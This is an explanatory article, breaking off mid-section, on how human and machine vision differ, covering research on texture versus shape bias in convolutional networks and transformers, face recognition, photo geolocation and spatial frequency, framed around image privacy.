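# How human and machine vision differ, and what the difference means for image privacy

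## What people and machines can take from an image

Image-recognition systems are computer programs that name objects, identify faces or describe scenes in pictures. People do the same with eyes and memory, and their answers often agree with the programs'. But people and programs can reach the same answer from different parts of a picture, which matters to anyone who wants to keep something in a photograph private.

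Suppose a passer-by photographs a street and posts the picture online. A woman in a ribbed wool scarf stands outside a bakery, holding a paper bag. The background includes a brick wall, part of a shop sign, a rack of bicycles and a tabby cat on a first-floor windowsill. The photograph is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Her face takes up about 200 by 200 pixels, roughly a third of one percent of the image.

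A friend would recognise her at once, and probably would in a much worse picture too. Menon, Kemp and White (2018), in *More than a sum of parts*, describe an earlier experiment in which people matched face photographs to poor-quality CCTV images. Those who knew the people in the images got about 90% right, and those who didn't know them did significantly worse. Their own experiment suggests why. Students watched short video clips of an unfamiliar face and then judged whether a new photograph showed the same person. They accepted 72% of the photographs that did show that person after two clips under one name, 65% after the same two clips under two different names, as if they were two people, and 57% after a single clip. A friend has merged hundreds of views of the woman's face into one memory, and can compare the photograph with that.

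From a photograph, a stranger can tell that someone is a woman, that the day is cold and that she has probably just bought bread, but would do badly at finding her in a second photograph. Ali and Chien (2025), in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, gave volunteers sets of 40 photographs, 20 each of two male celebrities, and asked them to sort each set into piles by person. The right answer was two piles, and the typical mistake was to take one man for several. Taiwanese volunteers made 2.8 piles on average for Taiwanese celebrities and 8.3 for Pakistani ones, while Pakistani volunteers made 2.8 for Pakistani celebrities and 6.4 for Taiwanese ones. Both groups sorted the unfamiliar men first, so practice may explain a little of the gap. But a third group, who knew none of the four men, also made about five or six piles per set.

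A face recognition system compares measurements. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a test of face recognition on Brazilian faces, the system takes a crop of the face at 112 by 112 pixels and turns it into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. To compare two photographs it computes the cosine similarity of their lists,

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. On good frontal portraits, pairs showing one person and pairs showing two people scored so differently that a threshold could separate them almost perfectly. On faces in profile, at low resolution or behind heavy occlusion, the two sets of scores overlapped a great deal.

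The system's advantage over both the friend and the stranger is scale. NIST, the US standards agency, ran its 2019 test of face search mainly on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Such a search ranks every stored face by similarity, so there is always a closest one, even if the right person is not on file. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) used this property to search collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images for the person who looked most like a suspect but was somebody else. The system might therefore name the woman outside the bakery correctly, or it might name her closest lookalike.

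### The photograph as a grid of numbers

A computer receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the intensity of red, green and blue. Twelve million pixels make 36 million numbers, and none of them marks where the woman ends and the wall begins. The computer receives every number exactly, including differences of one or two units that no one looking at a screen would notice.

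That grid contains several kinds of information. One is texture, a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) takes this definition from earlier work. The colours and edges in one part of the brick wall have much the same statistics as those in another part, and the same is true of the scarf's ribbing and the cat's fur. Enough objects side by side can also form a texture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of bottles, and a long enough rack of bicycles would do the same.

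Shape is the set of contours that describe an object's form, both along its outline and inside it. The outline alone is the silhouette. Global shape is the overall arrangement of the parts. In a cat, for example, the ears sit on the head, the head joins an arched back, and the tail hangs off the far end. Local shape is the contour of a small part, such as the point of one ear. Either can change while the other stays largely the same. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes experiments on silhouettes that were scrambled so that short stretches of edge kept their curvature but the global shape changed radically. The networks classified these almost as well as the originals. When the silhouettes kept their global shape but had jagged edges, classification became extremely poor.

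*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) separated texture from global shape in another way, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches in one pair show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so a viewer can tell which animal it is only from the arrangement.

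Spatial frequency describes how finely brightness varies across an image. Low frequencies carry broad forms, such as the dark mass of the wall against a pale sky, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as the mortar lines, the weave of the scarf and the woman's eyelashes. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies and leaves the low ones.

Semantic information is what a thing is and what is known about it, as opposed to how it looks. In the bakery picture, it includes the facts that the shop is a bakery, that bakeries sell bread, and that cats on windowsills usually belong to somebody. Context is the surrounding scene and the background knowledge that a viewer uses to interpret an object or person. The paper bag may be only a brown smudge, but in the hand of someone outside a bakery it is almost certainly a bag of bread. Context can also reveal where a picture was taken.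 In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how models infer location from photographs, one model's instructions list landmarks, text, architecture, road signs and vegetation among the evidence that deserves weight. The bakery picture contains at least two of these, even without the woman's face.

### How a model gets from pixels to an answer

Most current image-recognition systems are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Weinman's *Readings*, an outline for a university course on computer vision, describes training as fitting a function to example data by small steps toward improvement. Developers run a photograph through the network, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a very large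 number of photographs.

Nobody specifies which parts of the picture the network should use. Training reinforces whatever patterns lower the error, and the patterns that a network comes to respond to are its features. Geirhos and colleagues use "feature" for properties of the network and "cue" for properties of the object, such as its colour or outline. The distinction is useful because a network can have features that match no cue a person would name. *Comparative Vision Science*, an overview from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes vision systems that pick up patterns people largely ignore but that help to predict the right answer on the training task. For example, if most of the cats in the training photographs sat on windowsills, a feature for windowsills would lower the error.

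A convolutional network (CNN) builds up its description of an image from small local filters. A filter is a little grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays it over one spot in the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products, moves along by one pixel and does the same again. In symbols, the output at position (i, j) is

H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) × X(i + a, j + b),

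where X is the image, K the filter, u a constant, and the sum runs over the offsets a and b from −1 to 1. A large output means that the filter's pattern is present at that spot. A filter for horizontal mortar lines would give a strong response at every course of bricks, because the same weights apply everywhere. The resulting map of responses is a feature map, and each layer computes many of them in parallel. The saving is enormous. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a textbook chapter, connecting every pixel of a one-megapixel greyscale image to every position in an output of equal size would take 10¹² weights, while a layer of 64 filters of size 3 by 3 on a colour image needs 1,792 adjustable numbers. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so its outputs depend on a wider area: two 3 by 3 layers together cover 5 by 5 pixels.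 After many layers the network combines what is left into one score per category. A lecturer at Georgia Tech points out the assumption in this design, which is that nearby pixels matter more than distant ones. The cat's ear and the cat's tail can affect the same calculation only after several layers.

A vision transformer (ViT) does not make that assumption. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Purdue University's *Notebook 4* gives a small example in which an 8 by 8 image becomes four patches of 4 by 4; a common full-size case is a 224 by 224 image in 256 patches of 14 by 14. For each patch, the network then uses a method called attention to compute how relevant every other patch is, and updates the patch's list with a mixture of all the others, weighted by relevance. A patch showing an animal's ear can therefore use information from a patch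 showing its tail as early as the first layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Transformers for Vision* describes one additional list that passes through the layers with the patches' lists, which the final stage converts into the label.

Doshi and colleagues tested how much the long-distance exchange matters by restricting attention, one layer at a time, in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. When each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the model became much worse at telling the wolf from the elephant, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. Limiting patches to more distant ones had little effect. A transformer trained on labelled photographs lost less when limited to nearby patches, but it had scored poorly on the picture pairs to begin with (24%, against 61% for DINOv2). The architecture allows a network to use global shape, but how much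 it does so seems to depend on its training.

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. Typically, a vision transformer converts the photograph into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these along with the words of the question and produces an answer one piece of text at a time. Someone can ask questions the developers didn't foresee, such as what the woman has just bought or which city she is in. Text in the image strongly influences the answers. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026), a paper on designing charts for machines, argues that much of what these models get out of a chart is the text printed on it. Charts are an unusual kind of image, but photographs can also contain text, such as a shop sign.

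Such models are also good at naming places. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that between 56% and 98% of the images in standard photo-location tests came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data. When they removed those photographers from the reference data of two tests, two general vision-language models with no special training for the task ranked first and second, ahead of the specialised systems. Part of the specialised systems' earlier lead had come from recognising the photographer, which few human viewers would think of doing.

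### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

Writers on human and machine vision often contrast texture with shape, fine detail with coarse detail, and visual likeness with meaning. Each of these contrasts can vary while the others stay the same. They are easy to confuse because texture is often fine, overall form is often coarse, and shape feels closer to what a thing really is.

Shape and texture can each be coarse or fine. Broad stripes on the bakery's awning would be a texture at a low spatial frequency, while the spokes of a bicycle wheel are shape at a high one. Hybrid images, which Aude Oliva and Philippe Schyns developed in the 1990s, combine the coarse content of one photograph with the fine detail of another. In the best-known example, a viewer sees Albert Einstein's face from close up and Marilyn Monroe's from across the room. The contours of both faces are shape, but they are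 at different spatial frequencies.

Shape and meaning are just as easy to separate. Most people will still call the tabby a cat if they see only its outline cut out of black paper. They use global shape without texture, and they don't reason about meaning, because the outline resembles others they have learned to call "cat". A program could do the same from stored outlines without any information about what cats are. A viewer uses meaning when they conclude that somebody lives behind that window and was probably at home recently enough to open it. Texture can also carry meaning. For example, the friend may recognise the ribbing of the scarf because she knitted it.

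*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a scheme for classifying the abilities of AI systems, describes a continuous spectrum from detecting contrast to understanding a scene, with naming a cat somewhere in between. Questions about texture and shape, spatial frequency, and meaning still need different experiments. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This was evidence that the networks relied more on texture than on shape, but it didn't show which spatial frequencies they used or whether they used meaning at all.

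A privacy protection for the woman outside the bakery affects both people, such as the friend or the stranger, and machines, such as the face recognition system or the vision-language model. People and machines may use different parts of the same image. Blurring her face could keep the stranger from recognizing her but still leave enough information for a machine to identify her. A faint computed pattern could cause a machine to make errors without the friend noticing any change.

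## Do machines recognise objects by texture?

For much of the 2010s, researchers commonly assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape. In this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis and proposed a rival, the texture hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns matter more to the networks than overall form. Their experiment became the standard test of the question, but it has also drawn much criticism, some of it justified.

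### Evidence that small patterns can be enough

To test for texture, researchers first need a way to measure it. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge used one in 2015 that starts from a network's feature maps, the grids of responses that each filter produces. They multiplied the maps together in pairs, position by position, and added up the products over the whole image. The resulting table of totals is a Gram matrix. Its entry for filters i and j is

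G(i, j) = Σ F(i, k) × F(j, k),

where F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k and the sum runs over all positions.

A Gram matrix records which patterns occur together in an image and how strongly, but not where. Suppose a network has one filter for horizontal mortar lines and one for reddish colour, and the image has only four positions. The mortar filter gives 2, 0, 1, 3 and the red filter gives 1, 2, 0, 1. To fill the matrix, we multiply the responses of each pair of filters at each position and add the results. Mortar with itself gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 14, mortar with red gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 5, and red with itself gives 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. If we shuffle the positions so that the third comes first, then the first, the fourth and the second, the responses become 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 2, but the totals are still 14, 5 and 6. The matrix therefore captures almost everything that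 matters about a brick wall, but loses the order of a cat's head, back and tail.

Gatys and colleagues then gave a simple classifier only a network's Gram matrices. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it did almost as well as the full network, so the layout of the image added little. But the classifier may have used more than texture in the ordinary sense. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger areas, and one of them may respond to a whole ear. The Gram matrix would then contain a count of ears. It discards the arrangement of the image but keeps the shape of small parts, and much of the later dispute comes from this.

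BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, gave more direct evidence. A BagNet has the general design of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, but each of its features depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. It adds up the evidence from all the patches without using their positions. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 9-pixel patch covers about one six-hundredth of the area. Brendel and Bethge tested the networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of test images, compared with 80.3% for 17-pixel patches, 86.4% for 33-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

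BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet images correctly from small patches alone. This doesn't prove that networks with access to the whole image also rely on small patches, although nothing in their training would lead them to do otherwise.

In its first experiment, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, an ordinary 19-layer convolutional network, on 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half artefacts, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's top guess matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for 31. The network mostly failed, and its results show no bias towards texture, although people sometimes cite them as early evidence of one. Shape seemed to help somewhat with the artefacts and little or not at all with the animals.

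The paper's stronger result comes from the altered silhouettes. Scrambling their global shape cut human accuracy to 28% but hardly affected the networks, while jagged edges ruined the networks' answers and caused people no difficulty. Texture plays no part in this difference, since a black silhouette has none.

### Setting shape against texture

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Robert Geirhos and his co-workers came to suspect that machines recognise objects by texture. They had been thinking about what changes most in an image when someone adds a little noise. Geirhos told the magazine that an object's shape stays more or less intact, but the local structure "gets distorted super fast when you add a bit of noise".

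Geirhos and colleagues began with images in which shape and texture did not conflict. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cats, elephants, trucks, clocks and bottles. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category, such as a close-up of elephant skin or a crowd of bottles. People and networks recognised nearly all of these, and greyscale versions of the objects too. When the team reduced the objects to black silhouettes or line-like edges, the networks did much worse than people. The team points out another possible explanation. The networks had trained on photographs and had never seen a silhouette, so they might have failed at any unfamiliar kind of picture.

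They therefore built cue-conflict images, which look roughly like photographs but have the shape of one object and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until its Gram matrices match those of the texture image and its deeper feature maps match those of the object photograph. The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images in which both categories were the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

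In each trial, a volunteer in a dark booth looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then an image for 200, then a patch of noise for another 200. The noise limits further visual processing of the image, which makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes each image in a single pass. The volunteer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Ninety-seven people completed 48,560 trials across nine experiments. The main cue-conflict result comes from 12,800 trials by ten of these people.

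The score from this experiment is now the usual measure of shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If an image shows a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" counts as a texture answer, and any other answer is not counted. Shape answers made up 95.9% of people's counted answers but 22.1% of ResNet-50's, and the other 77.9% of ResNet-50's followed the texture. The share of shape answers was 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

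Several control experiments supported the result. Ten new volunteers who were told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture still chose the shape a substantial part of the time, so the human preference is hard to suppress. A network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images, had a similar texture bias. The weakest support came from images made without style transfer, by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs, much as in the VGG-19 experiment. The networks relied less on texture with these images, which the team thought were harder to interpret.

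### Training on pictures with the wrong surface

If training on ImageNet teaches networks to rely on texture, training on a version with useless textures should produce a different network. Geirhos and colleagues made such a version, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting every photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline but might get the brushwork of a seascape. They used a faster style transfer method than the one used for the test images, so that the network could not just learn the quirks of a single method.

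A ResNet-50 trained on these repainted pictures scored 81% for shape bias, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network's preference for texture must therefore have come at least partly from its training data. Without further training, the new network had the right label among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the ordinary network did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones. The new network also handled most kinds of distortion better, but not blur.

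BagNets provided a check that repainting had removed the useful small patterns. When they were trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 10.0% for the BagNet with 9-pixel patches and from 86.4% to 48.9% for the one with 33-pixel patches. The full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A network therefore needs something larger than a small patch to do well on the repainted pictures, but these results don't show how much larger. It might combine several neighbouring patches into a paw, for example, and never use the outline of the whole animal. It might also learn mainly to ignore surfaces, which would raise its shape bias even if its handling of shape did not change.

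### Problems with the test images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the earlier paper. Three of their objections concern how the cue-conflict experiment was set up.

Style transfer puts the texture everywhere, including the background. An airplane with clock texture is a small airplane shape in a picture full of clock pattern. A convolutional network adds up evidence over all positions, so the texture contributes more evidence than the shape. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version of the images with texture inside the object only, and shape bias rose consistently. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised pictures, even though the shapes had not changed. This is strong evidence against treating the original shape-bias score as a measure of how well a network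 handles shape, though Doshi and colleagues used a variant of the score that adjusts for each network's baseline accuracy on shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the transferred texture includes colour and often bits of contour, such as parts of a chair in the "chair texture" laid over a boat. The contours remain because the Gram matrix keeps small parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the textures contain some shape. Across categories, the networks' accuracy on the transferred textures correlated to some degree with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings, which should not happen if the textures contained no shape.

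The remaining objection concerns the human result. Volunteers answered by clicking on one of 16 icons, which were silhouettes of the objects. Someone unsure how to classify a cat with elephant skin could simply match its outline to an icon. This could have raised the 95.9%, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it. The control in which volunteers were told to report texture can't settle the matter, because it used the same icons. Experiments with other ways of answering can, and two are described below.

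Kim and colleagues tested whether people could identify both cues. They showed the cue-conflict images to 22 people and asked for the shape category and the texture category of each. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Part of the human preference for shape in the original experiment may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify. The networks had recognised all the source textures, because the original experiment used only source images that all four networks classified correctly. It applied no such filter for people.

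### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the contest between cues with cue suppression. They weaken one cue, leave the others as intact as they can, and measure how much accuracy survives:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original images.

They picked 50 photographs for each of the same 16 categories, 800 in all. To weaken global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces. To weaken local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose 36 pieces were each about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so that fur turns smooth while the edge of the animal stays fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of the five versions, for 200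 milliseconds. They then clicked on a category name in an alphabetical list without icons, or chose "not clear".

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

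The figures, from Burgert and colleagues, are shares of original accuracy. The last two rows are convolutional networks designed to be efficient. ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when images lost most of their fine surface detail, but only 28% after the 36-piece shuffle, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% after the shuffle, so the design alone does not determine the weakness.

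People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when nine large pieces of the image were in the wrong places, so for clear photographs of common objects they hardly needed the overall arrangement either. People do use global shape when nothing else is left, as in silhouettes. It is much less clear that they rely on it in ordinary pictures, where a dog's face is still recognisable in the wrong corner.

The 80% and 28% results are hard to compare because the two treatments differ in strength. On 800 ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, which measures fine detail and local contrast, while the 36-piece shuffle left only 18% of the shape score, which measures edges. Because the shuffle removed more of its cue than the filter did, its larger effect on accuracy is unsurprising. If the filter had removed four-fifths of the texture, the networks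 would probably have lost more than 20%, though these figures don't show how much more.

Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges where the pieces meet. In a control experiment, the team drew only these seams onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone cut the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its accuracy, and the full shuffle cut it to 7%. With a 4 by 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The seams therefore account for much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. In the 36-piece shuffle, each piece is 37 pixels wide, slightly wider than the largest patch a BagNet uses, so a network that only counted small patches would lose little except at the seams. The remaining loss suggests that ResNet-50, unlike a BagNet, also uses relations between neighbouring patches, over distances greater than 37 pixels.

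The 800 photographs were also easy ones, mostly those on which a ResNet-50 had been most confident. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, relative accuracy averaged 62% after texture smoothing and 24% after the 36-piece shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of categories, but a 38% loss is sizeable for a filter that removes half of the texture. The categories that depended least on local shape included zebra, spider's web, corn and stone wall, roughly as a person would guess.

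Burgert and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of image, including five medical collections covering tissue, blood cells, skin, retinas and chest X-rays. The researchers subtracted the accuracy of random guessing from both the top and bottom of the fraction because the collections had different numbers of categories. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, as one would expect where diagnosis depends partly on a stain or the shade of a mole. The X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. Models trained on five collections of satellite and aerial pictures relied on texture more than those in any other group, and they also relied markedly on colour. A field seen from above is mostly texture, and its outline gives little clue to what grows there.

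These results fit the idea that a network uses whatever separates the categories in its training data. The same architecture can rely mostly on local contours, colour or surface pattern, so asking whether machines in general recognise objects by texture is less useful than asking what a particular system was trained on.

### Cleaner images and a separate score for each cue

The shape-bias formula has a flaw that better images would not fix. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%, although it recognises almost nothing. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score. The score also rises when a network gets worse at texture, even if it gets no better at shape.

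A network can become more shape-biased without getting better at recognising shapes. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small computed changes to its input, raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to as much as 74%. But when Kim and colleagues tested the same network on plain contour images, its score for shape had fallen from 0.56 to 0.43.

Those scores come from REFINED-BIAS, a replacement test with new images. It has 20 categories of 300 images each. People identify ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by surface, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. For a shape image, software cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them without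 leaving a visible grid. Each image contains only one cue, so shape and texture don't compete.

The scoring uses all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Cue-conflict scoring reduces a network's predictions to 16 categories, and Kim and colleagues worried that this could turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", then dropping "rabbit" from the list makes it look as though the network saw a cat. For each image they therefore find the rank r of the correct label among all the network's guesses and average the reciprocals:

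sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r.

A correct label contributes 1 to the score if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and 1/100 if ranked hundredth. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture. Its relative preference for shape is the shape score divided by the sum of the two.

People found the new images much clearer. Agreement among 66 raters was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the old images. The raters identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

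On these images the standard ResNet-50 scored almost equally for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), so its 78% texture bias disappears. Very little of the change comes from the rule about labels, since counting all 1,000 labels on the old images still gives ResNet-50 a shape bias of less than 20%. Most of it must come from the images and from testing the cues separately. Some networks still scored higher for texture. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, and VGG-16 scored 0.55 and 0.67. Among the convolutional networks, those whose features depended on larger areas of the image generally scored higher for shape and lower for texture.

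The balance REFINED-BIAS finds between shape and texture depends on which categories represent each, because it compares the outlines of objects such as hourglasses with the surfaces of others such as strawberries. When Kim and colleagues tried categories without a distinctive shape or surface, training methods meant to encourage shape no longer produced a significant shift. They also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the expected answer for such methods, which favours a test that confirms their expectations. The two cues never appear together, so the test measures what a network can recognise from each, but not what the network does when they disagree.

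### The shape of the whole object

None of these tests isolates global shape in a picture that still has an ordinary surface. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues come closest. Each pair arranges the same 16 patches into two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so random guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs. This avoids the main fault of the shape-bias formula, because a network can't raise its score by getting worse at texture.

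ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right, or 17%. The three BagNets got two, one and four. BagNets are well suited to using the places where two patches meet, so their low scores rule out the suspicion that a network could solve the puzzle that way. At every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, the internal descriptions of a wolf and an elephant built from the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves built from different pieces. Training on stylised pictures, which had sharply raised shape bias, did little or nothing to improve the anagram score.

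So the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs relied less on surface texture but did not become much better at recognising whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had described its new features as shape-based, which may well be true of local shape. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the anagram score. Some recent transformers come close to the human score, so the weakness is specific to certain networks. The anagrams are artificial, however. An image generator painted them in simple black paint on grey, and people again answered with icons.

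In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) asked whether earlier tests had put the networks at a disadvantage by removing shading. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin looks flat and lacks much of the information about the cat's form. The team took 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, rendered each from 12 angles, and covered every view with each of 100 textures from the same ten categories. They made one version with shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on one another, and another with only the texture inside a flat outline.

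A group of 125 students named the objects in the samples first by shape and then, in a separate block, by texture. They pressed a key for each category, so the icons that worried Burgert and colleagues played no part. In the viewpoint experiment that followed, each image stayed on the screen until they answered. People still identified the objects by shape much better than any of the networks, including two transformers and a ResNet-50 trained partly on stylised pictures. The gap was wider when only the outline was available. With shading, the networks' texture bias shrank, so missing depth cues had caused some of their bias in flat images.

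Shading helped people most when they saw an object from an awkward angle, such as an elephant from behind, where the outline reveals little. It helped the networks most on familiar views. Cutler and colleagues take this to mean that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The inference is reasonable, but a network might show the same result simply because it had seen few elephants from behind. The inference also concerns networks trained on single labelled photographs. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that networks trained on sequences of views matched human accuracy in three-dimensional perception experiments.

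### Preference and reliance

The texture hypothesis still has defenders. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, accepts that the cue-conflict images put texture in the background, but raises a similar objection to suppression, which never removes either cue completely. A smoothed photograph of a cat still has some fur in it, so a network that still recognises the cat may be relying on leftover texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, and their measurement of 52% remaining texture shows that it is not small.

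Kayyam also distinguishes being sensitive to shape from letting shape decide when the cues disagree. For example, a network might add up evidence, with a cat's contours worth 3 points for "cat", its fur worth 4 points for "cat", and elephant skin worth 4 points for "elephant". It would always label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 4 points to 3, so its shape bias would be 0%. If the fur were smoothed away entirely, the contours would still give "cat" 3 points and nothing else would get any, so the network would keep all of its accuracy and appear not to need texture. Both measurements are correct. Cue conflict measures which cue the network prefers, and a slight difference in strength can decide every case. Suppression measures how much the network relies on a cue, which can look useless if another cue is a good substitute.

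Kayyam tested the two approaches together on a toy problem. In the training images, which were 28 by 28 pixels, squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough for a perfect score. When the networks then saw striped circles and dotted squares, they classified them by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two methods agreed. But these images are much simpler than photographs, and the choice of stripes and dots partly determines which cue is easier to learn. The experiment shows that texture can dominate when both cues are equally informative, but it doesn't measure how strong each cue is in ImageNet. Kayyam also argues that the bias comes from the architecture, but this causal claim needs other evidence.

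All of these tests are consistent with the view that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training recognise objects mainly from local structure, meaning surface patterns and the contours of small parts, and use the arrangement of the whole object much less than people can. How much they rely on surface patterns versus small contours depends on the test, the images and the training data, so it is too simple to say that networks see texture and people see shape. Such a network could probably label the cat in the bakery photograph from a patch of striped fur and the point of an ear, even if someone had moved the ear to the wrong end of the animal.

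## Fine detail and faint patterns that people do not use

Many networks rely on local structure, but that finding does not show how fine the structure is. A patch of striped fur contains both broad bands and single hairs, and a network could be using either, or something fainter that people would not notice. Researchers have studied this by splitting images into spatial frequencies and by looking for patterns too faint to see that still help a network find the right answer.

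### Which frequencies people and networks need

A sum of waves can reproduce any row of pixels exactly. For a row N pixels wide,

brightness(x) = Σ A(k) × cos(2πkx / N + φ(k)),

where k is the number of full cycles a wave makes across the row, A(k) is its strength and φ(k) sets where it starts. Whole images work the same way, with waves running in every direction. The finest wave that fits into 224 pixels has 112 cycles, with one light and one dark pixel in each. To filter an image, software computes the strengths, weakens some of them and adds the waves up again. A low-pass filter keeps the waves with few cycles and so blurs the picture, while a high-pass filter keeps those with many. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the band from 20 to 40 cycles is one octave wide, and so is the band from 40 to 80.

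Critical band masking, a method from hearing research, shows which frequency band an observer needs. The experimenter adds noise in one band and strengthens it until the observer starts to fail, then repeats this for the next band. Noise in a band that the observer doesn't use should have little effect on performance.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, ran this test on 14 people and 76 neural networks. They took photographs from 16 everyday categories, turned them grey and cut the contrast to 20%, so that the noise wouldn't push pixels past black or white. The noise came in seven bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and in four strengths. Each person classified 1,100 images by clicking on one of 16 buttons, with no time limit. For each band the team worked out how much noise brought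 accuracy down to 50%, and then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. An observer's bandwidth is the width of this curve at half its height,

bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ,

where σ is the curve's standard deviation in octaves.

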